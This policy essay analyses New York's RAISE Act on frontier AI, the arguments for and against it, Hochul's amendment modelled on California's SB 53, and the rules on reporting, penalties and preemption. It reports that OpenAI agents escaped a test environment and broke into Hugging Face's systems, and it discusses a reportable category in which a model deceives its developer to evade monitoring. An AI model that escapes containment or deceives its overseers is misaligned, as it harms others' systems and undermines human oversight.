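Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argues that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" because it offered no examples, metrics or probability thresholds for an unreasonable risk. The article is right that the bill left the term undefined, but it is less persuasive about the attorney general's power, since the attorney general would have had to convince a court. It also misstates the bill elsewhere, saying that a critical harm required 100 million injured people rather than 100 and describing yearly independent reviews that the legislature had deleted.

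Frazier doubted that courts would do much better, because state judges often lack training in AI, researchers had not agreed on which precautions work, and later courts might feel bound by early rulings based on mistakes. He predicted a "liability lottery", with companies writing ever longer test reports to protect themselves.

Salib replied that all laws contain some vague terms. A legislature can write a precise rule, such as a speed limit, or a general standard, such as a duty to drive carefully. Salib thought a standard had advantages for AI because nobody yet knew the best precautions, and the bill let companies choose their own.

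His defense works better for the safety plan than for the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. A company unsure what a reasonable plan contains can add more to it at modest cost. If it is unsure whether a risk is unreasonable, it has to decide whether to hold back a model that cost over $100 million to train. The sponsors advertised that their bill created no new regulator, but this also left companies with no specialist agency to consult before deciding.

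Clark also complained that a company might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before enforcement began. Bores answered that a right to fix violations first would make enforcement "effectively toothless". That is a strong reason to deny a second chance to a company that releases a dangerous model, but a weaker one when a company leaves a section out of its plan, and the bill treated both alike.

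### Would companies have to report before they knew the facts?

Clark thought the definition of a safety incident was so broad, and the 72-hour deadline so short, that companies would report too much and neglect their real problems. Bores replied that New York's financial companies already had the same deadline for cyber incidents, and that the bill asked only for a short initial report. Mowshowitz doubted that writing two sentences would interfere with an emergency response.

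These replies answer the objection to the deadline. The bill banned false statements only when a company made them knowingly, so an honest early mistake would not have broken the law. Clark's point about breadth is harder to dismiss. A company could be fined for failing to report an incident and had little to lose by reporting a doubtful one. Cautious lawyers would probably have sent the state many reports of little value, and the burden would have fallen mostly on the officials who had to read them.

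### Would companies withhold models from New York?

The joint letter warned that companies might hesitate to offer advanced AI in New York, and the AI Alliance expected providers of free models to prohibit New York companies from using them. Some companies had already kept products out of Europe because of its regulations. Bores told TechCrunch that he did not want to underestimate "political pettiness", but that companies had no economic reason to leave the state with the country's third-largest economy. He later noted that Wall Street had not moved to Delaware after New York imposed cybersecurity rules on financial institutions in 2017 and passed a data-security law in 2019.

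This argument is convincing for companies that sell access to their models, since they would lose far more revenue by leaving New York than they would save on compliance. It is less convincing for companies that give their models away, because they earn nothing directly from New York users. They could exclude the state in a license, although that might not keep copies out or end their duties under the bill.

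The joint letter also accused New York of trying to regulate developers with no direct business ties to the state. The amendments largely met this objection by limiting the bill to models with a connection to New York.

### Did the legislature rush?

Opponents complained that the bill had no public hearing. Mowshowitz replied that New York bills do not ordinarily get one. Bores told Transformer in October 2025 that he had given the leading AI companies a first draft around October 2024, about five months before he introduced the bill, and a second that December. He said that some responded in detail, while others, notably venture capital groups in California, declined to suggest changes and later spent money to defeat the bill.

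The companies had ample warning. The public had only three days to read the final text, and the Senate did not debate it. But the last amendments mostly removed duties, so those who wanted audits and employee protections had the most reason to complain about haste.

### Should Congress act instead?

Frazier warned that fifty states could impose conflicting demands on the same companies, and argued for federal regulation. Clark also preferred a single national rule, but said Anthropic would keep engaging with state bills in the meantime.

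Congress was then considering preventing such a patchwork. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed to block states from regulating AI models for ten years, and the House passed the moratorium as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's large legislative package. The moratorium could have made the RAISE Act useless. A later version let states regulate AI at the risk of losing federal funding, so the act could have cost New York money. Gounardes (2025) said in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, a joint statement with Bores, that the plan would create a "10-year regulatory vacuum".

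Salib gave the fullest reply to the patchwork objection, arguing that no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, so the first one could not conflict with any other. Later states could copy it, and if states passed incompatible laws, Congress could still override them. He saw little chance of a federal safety law soon, because the Trump administration openly opposed one, and the moratorium would outlast Trump's term. Bores agreed that a federal law would be best, but told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists".

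Congress removed the moratorium from the package in July, Morgan Lewis reported that month, leaving the states free to legislate. This strengthened the sponsors' position, since opponents were now asking New York to wait for a federal law that Congress had not passed. California's SB 53, enacted that autumn, gave less support to Salib's hope that states would copy one another. It applied most of its duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, while New York's bill based its threshold on computing costs.

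## What later events show about the dispute

A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot rewrite it. Governors get around this with a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that the legislature promises to pass in exchange for a signature. Hochul has made active use of chapter amendments, according to two New York lawyers, Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. She used one to replace almost the whole text of the RAISE Act, so the bill the two sides fought over in June 2025 was never properly tested in practice. Later events still bear on most of their disagreements.

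### How Hochul replaced the text

Hochul's model was California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed on 29 September 2025. It makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but lets them decide which models to release. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a nearly word-for-word copy of it. She treated the copy as her best offer, but the sponsors could not accept a bill weakened that much. Both sides had little time, because the bill would have died if she had not signed it by the end of the year. Technology lobbyists had also pressed for New York to match California, arguing that companies needed uniform rules, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

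The compromise kept California's text as its base. The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a new state office with wider powers than California's, and a requirement that developers describe "in detail" how they handle risks. They lost the test based on computing spending and the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. Hochul signed the bill as passed on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in the new year.

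| | Passed bill | Amended law | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the largest developers | Over $100 million in compute costs for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deployment bar | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty, first / later violation | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $3 million | $1 million / $1 million |
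| Special protection for AI companies' employees | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | No |

Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. That claim was defensible on deadlines, penalties and oversight, but California protects whistleblowers at AI companies and New York has no equivalent. The legislature had cut whistleblower protections and the yearly outside audit from the bill before it voted in June 2025, though Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* mistakenly lists both among the things the 2026 amendment removed.

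### Eight days in March

The passed bill was to take effect on the 90th day after it became law, 19 March 2026. The amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. That change took effect when she signed it, and the text did not backdate it.

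The passed bill appears to have been in force for eight days, including its deployment bar and $30 million penalties. The law firm Alston & Bird had given 19 March as the effective date, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)* records the act as in force from that day. The state is not known to have enforced it in that time. Everyone involved knew that a replacement had already passed, so the episode is no evidence of how the bill would have worked.

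The state began preparing for the amended law in the autumn. On 21 September, Hochul announced Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, as the first full-time hire for DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, will lead the unit and that hiring was under way.

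### The deployment bar

Hochul complained in her approval memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The published extracts do not mention the deployment bar, so her reasons for dropping it can only be inferred. Her complaint resembles the objection that Frazier and Reason Foundation had made to the undefined term "unreasonable risk". But if she had only wanted more precision, she could have asked for a definition instead of removing the duty.

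In its place, the amended law requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. For example, a company that promises in its framework to withhold any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons would break the law by releasing one. If the company promised only that senior staff would weigh the risks, it could lawfully release the same model after they had done so.

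Bores's remark about companies grading their own homework applies better to the amended law than to his own bill. But the amendment removed the main ground for the AI Alliance's prediction of a "de facto ban" on large open models, because a company may now publish a model's weights if its own framework allows it.

By late 2026, legislators were again proposing legal powers to stop a model's release. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of them yet law, that would let the federal government block dangerous models. In New York, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second bill at the end of October. It would let the attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in the state, and let DIGIT limit the computing power a developer uses for training, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0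 would expand AI oversight* (2026). These proposals show that political opinion had moved toward the sponsors' position, though they do not resolve Frazier's question about how a judge would recognize an unreasonable risk.

Enforcing the frameworks should produce better evidence about whether the deployment bar was necessary. If companies write firm limits and hold back models that exceed them, it probably was not. The sponsors' case for the bar would be much stronger if a company loosened its framework shortly before releasing a model that the old version would have stopped. The amended law would require that company to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but gives the state no clear power to object.

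### Who gained and lost coverage

The amended law has two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also passes the revenue test, which includes its affiliates' revenue. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework and register.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the revenue test narrows the class of large developers, which is true for startups. The passed bill would have applied all its duties, including the deployment bar, to a company with no revenue that spent $2 billion on training a model. Under the amended law, that company has to report critical safety incidents and, when it releases the model, publish a short report giving facts such as the release date and intended uses. Safe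 Superintelligence, the startup that Transformer had identified as likely to be covered by the passed bill, could stay in this lighter tier as long as its revenue stayed low. The attorney general's penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that ignored its duties would face no fine under the act.

For rich companies, the change can instead widen coverage. The passed bill would not have covered a technology company with $50 billion in revenue that trained one model above 10^26 operations for $60 million, because the model cost less than $100 million. The amended law has no cost test and would cover the company in full. As computing gets cheaper, more rich companies will be covered only because of the amendment.

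City & State notes that the spending test would have covered Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenue. The difference matters for a startup such as DeepSeek, but not for Alibaba, whose revenue is far above the threshold. DeepSeek also benefits from the removal of the knowledge distillation clause, because a company that distills a larger model now counts as a frontier developer only if its own model passes 10^26 operations.

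Another change may extend the law to companies that the drafters had deliberately left out. The computing total now includes both the original training run and any fine-tuning or other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. On a literal reading, a ten-person startup that fine-tuned an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer, because its total would include someone else's computing. DIGIT could clarify this through its power to make rules. Even if covered, the startup would have only the lighter duties.

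The sponsors' new bill would return to a spending test, covering companies that have spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years. Whether New York needs this change should become clearer in 2027, because DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have registered. Anyone can compare that list with Epoch AI's estimates of which models exceed 10^26 operations. Revenue was the wrong test if the companies missing from the list have models as capable as those of the companies on it.

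### Which incidents companies must report

The sponsors won the dispute over the deadline. The amended law keeps the 72-hour limit and also requires developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The list of reportable events shrank, however. The amended law calls them critical safety incidents and recognizes four:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
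- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, meaning roughly more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require someone to have already been harmed. The bill the legislature passed required a company to report the theft of its model weights to the state if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, the company doesn't have to report the theft until someone is hurt, and by then the thief may have had the model for months.

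An incident in July 2026 helps to compare the two definitions. StateScoop reports that OpenAI's AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment during an evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither text was in force that month, and no court has applied either one to the incident.

The passed bill would probably have required a report. The agents did something nobody had asked them to do, and the controls meant to contain them failed. Those are two of the four events on the bill's list. The duty to report also depended on demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Agents that can break into one company unprompted might do the same to a bank or a hospital network, where the damage could be far greater. OpenAI could have argued that one intrusion was no evidence of a billion-dollar disaster, but it would have faced a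 possible $10 million fine for not reporting.

Under the amended law the answer is much less certain. The incident is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage on a catastrophic scale, so only the item on deception could apply. A model can escape a test environment, and so get around its developer's controls, without deceiving anyone. Whether the item applies would therefore depend on whether the agents hid what they were doing. The law exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which would help OpenAI only if the test had been set up to provoke deception. An unreleased research model might also lack the connection to New York that both texts require.

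The shorter list addresses Clark's complaint that companies would flood the state with trivial reports, but it omits many serious warnings. The amended law partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send DIGIT a quarterly summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The passed bill had no such requirement. However, a quarterly summary does not give the state prompt notice of a break-in. Ben Snyder of Encode, which supports the second bill, told StateScoop that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only a few days and limited access to company information.

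DIGIT must publish its first annual report on incidents in 2028, in anonymous and aggregated form. The individual reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders will have little other evidence. Few official reports in a year of many publicly known break-ins would suggest that the definition is too narrow, while many reports of trivial incidents would vindicate Clark. If the definition is too narrow, the office may be able to act without the legislature, since the law lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

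### Smaller fines and more officials

The maximum penalties fell by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and it is trivial for the leading developers. Anthropic spends $3 million on computing and infrastructure in about 40 minutes, based on Epoch AI's figure for the third quarter of 2026.

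The smaller fines are less likely to bankrupt a small lab, which was Frazier's worry, but a rich lab can more easily treat them as a cost of doing business. The passed bill expressly let the attorney general seek an injunction, which could have cost a company far more than any fine. The amendment left out that power, though the attorney general may still be able to obtain an injunction under New York's general law against persistent illegality in business.

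On the other hand, the state now has staff to oversee these companies, which partly addresses Frazier's concern about an understaffed attorney general. Companies can also consult DIGIT, a specialist agency that will be funded by fees from the large developers. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that James's office also issued an alert in September about an online portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development. The portal does not give workers the protection against retaliation that the original March version contained.

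Small fines can still work if companies fear the publicity of a lawsuit, and the first penalty case will be a fair test of this. If the company corrects its conduct and its rivals tighten their frameworks, $1 million will have been enough. If it pays the fine and doesn't change its conduct, the legislature will have good reason to restore the larger penalties or tie them to revenue.

### Would companies leave New York?

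In June 2025, opponents warned that companies would withhold models from New York. It is too early to judge that warning by what companies have done, because the lasting duties do not begin until January 2027. The prediction about the bill as passed will probably never be tested, because the clause most likely to drive open models away was removed. Companies also have less reason to leave than they did, since a developer that already publishes a framework for California can use nearly the same document in New York. After January 2027, a license or terms of service that exclude New Yorkers, or a release that reaches other states first, would be evidence for the warning.

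OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when Hochul signed the act, and Anthropic's head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, said that the two state laws "should inspire Congress to build on them". The companies were welcoming the agreed compromise, not the stricter text that Clark had criticized in June.

In November 2025, Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, announced that it would campaign against Bores, the bill's author, who was running for Congress. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so a leader of OpenAI was funding opposition to Bores a month before the company praised his law. The campaign is good evidence of how much some investors disliked this kind of legislation, but not of whether the RAISE Act would have harmed them.

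### Is there a patchwork?

While the bill awaited Hochul's decision, NetChoice's *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) warned of an "untenable compliance nightmare" if states adopted contradictory laws. Tech:NYC had also asked for a veto, but its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) called New York's alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Wiley Rein's lawyers were less satisfied and described the amended law as "another unique state standard".

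Both descriptions are accurate. The two states require the same framework and the same report when a company releases a model, but New York adds a faster deadline, registration, fees and an office that can write further rules. None of these additions conflicts with California's law. A company can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states within 72 hours, so the added burden is paperwork. A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's decision to copy California somewhat supports Salib's expectation that states would borrow from one another. The state laws would become a real patchwork if one state required something that another prohibited, or if DIGIT's rules made a separate New York framework necessary.

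The federal government objects even to the mild version. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and created a task force to challenge state laws that depart from it. Under the order, some states could also lose federal broadband money. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. Hochul later called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". The White House told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy.

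An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court. It could argue that New York is burdening trade between states, that compulsory safety reports violate companies' freedom of speech, or that federal policy displaces the state's. The last argument is weak while Congress has passed no law on the subject. The speech argument may have become stronger when Hochul replaced the deployment bar with more disclosure, because the amended law depends almost entirely on making companies publish and report information. When Hochul signed the law, Berman and Oberfield considered it an open question whether such suits would succeed. A judgment on either state's law would largely answer that question, and Congress could settle the dispute at any time by passing a statute that overrides both laws.
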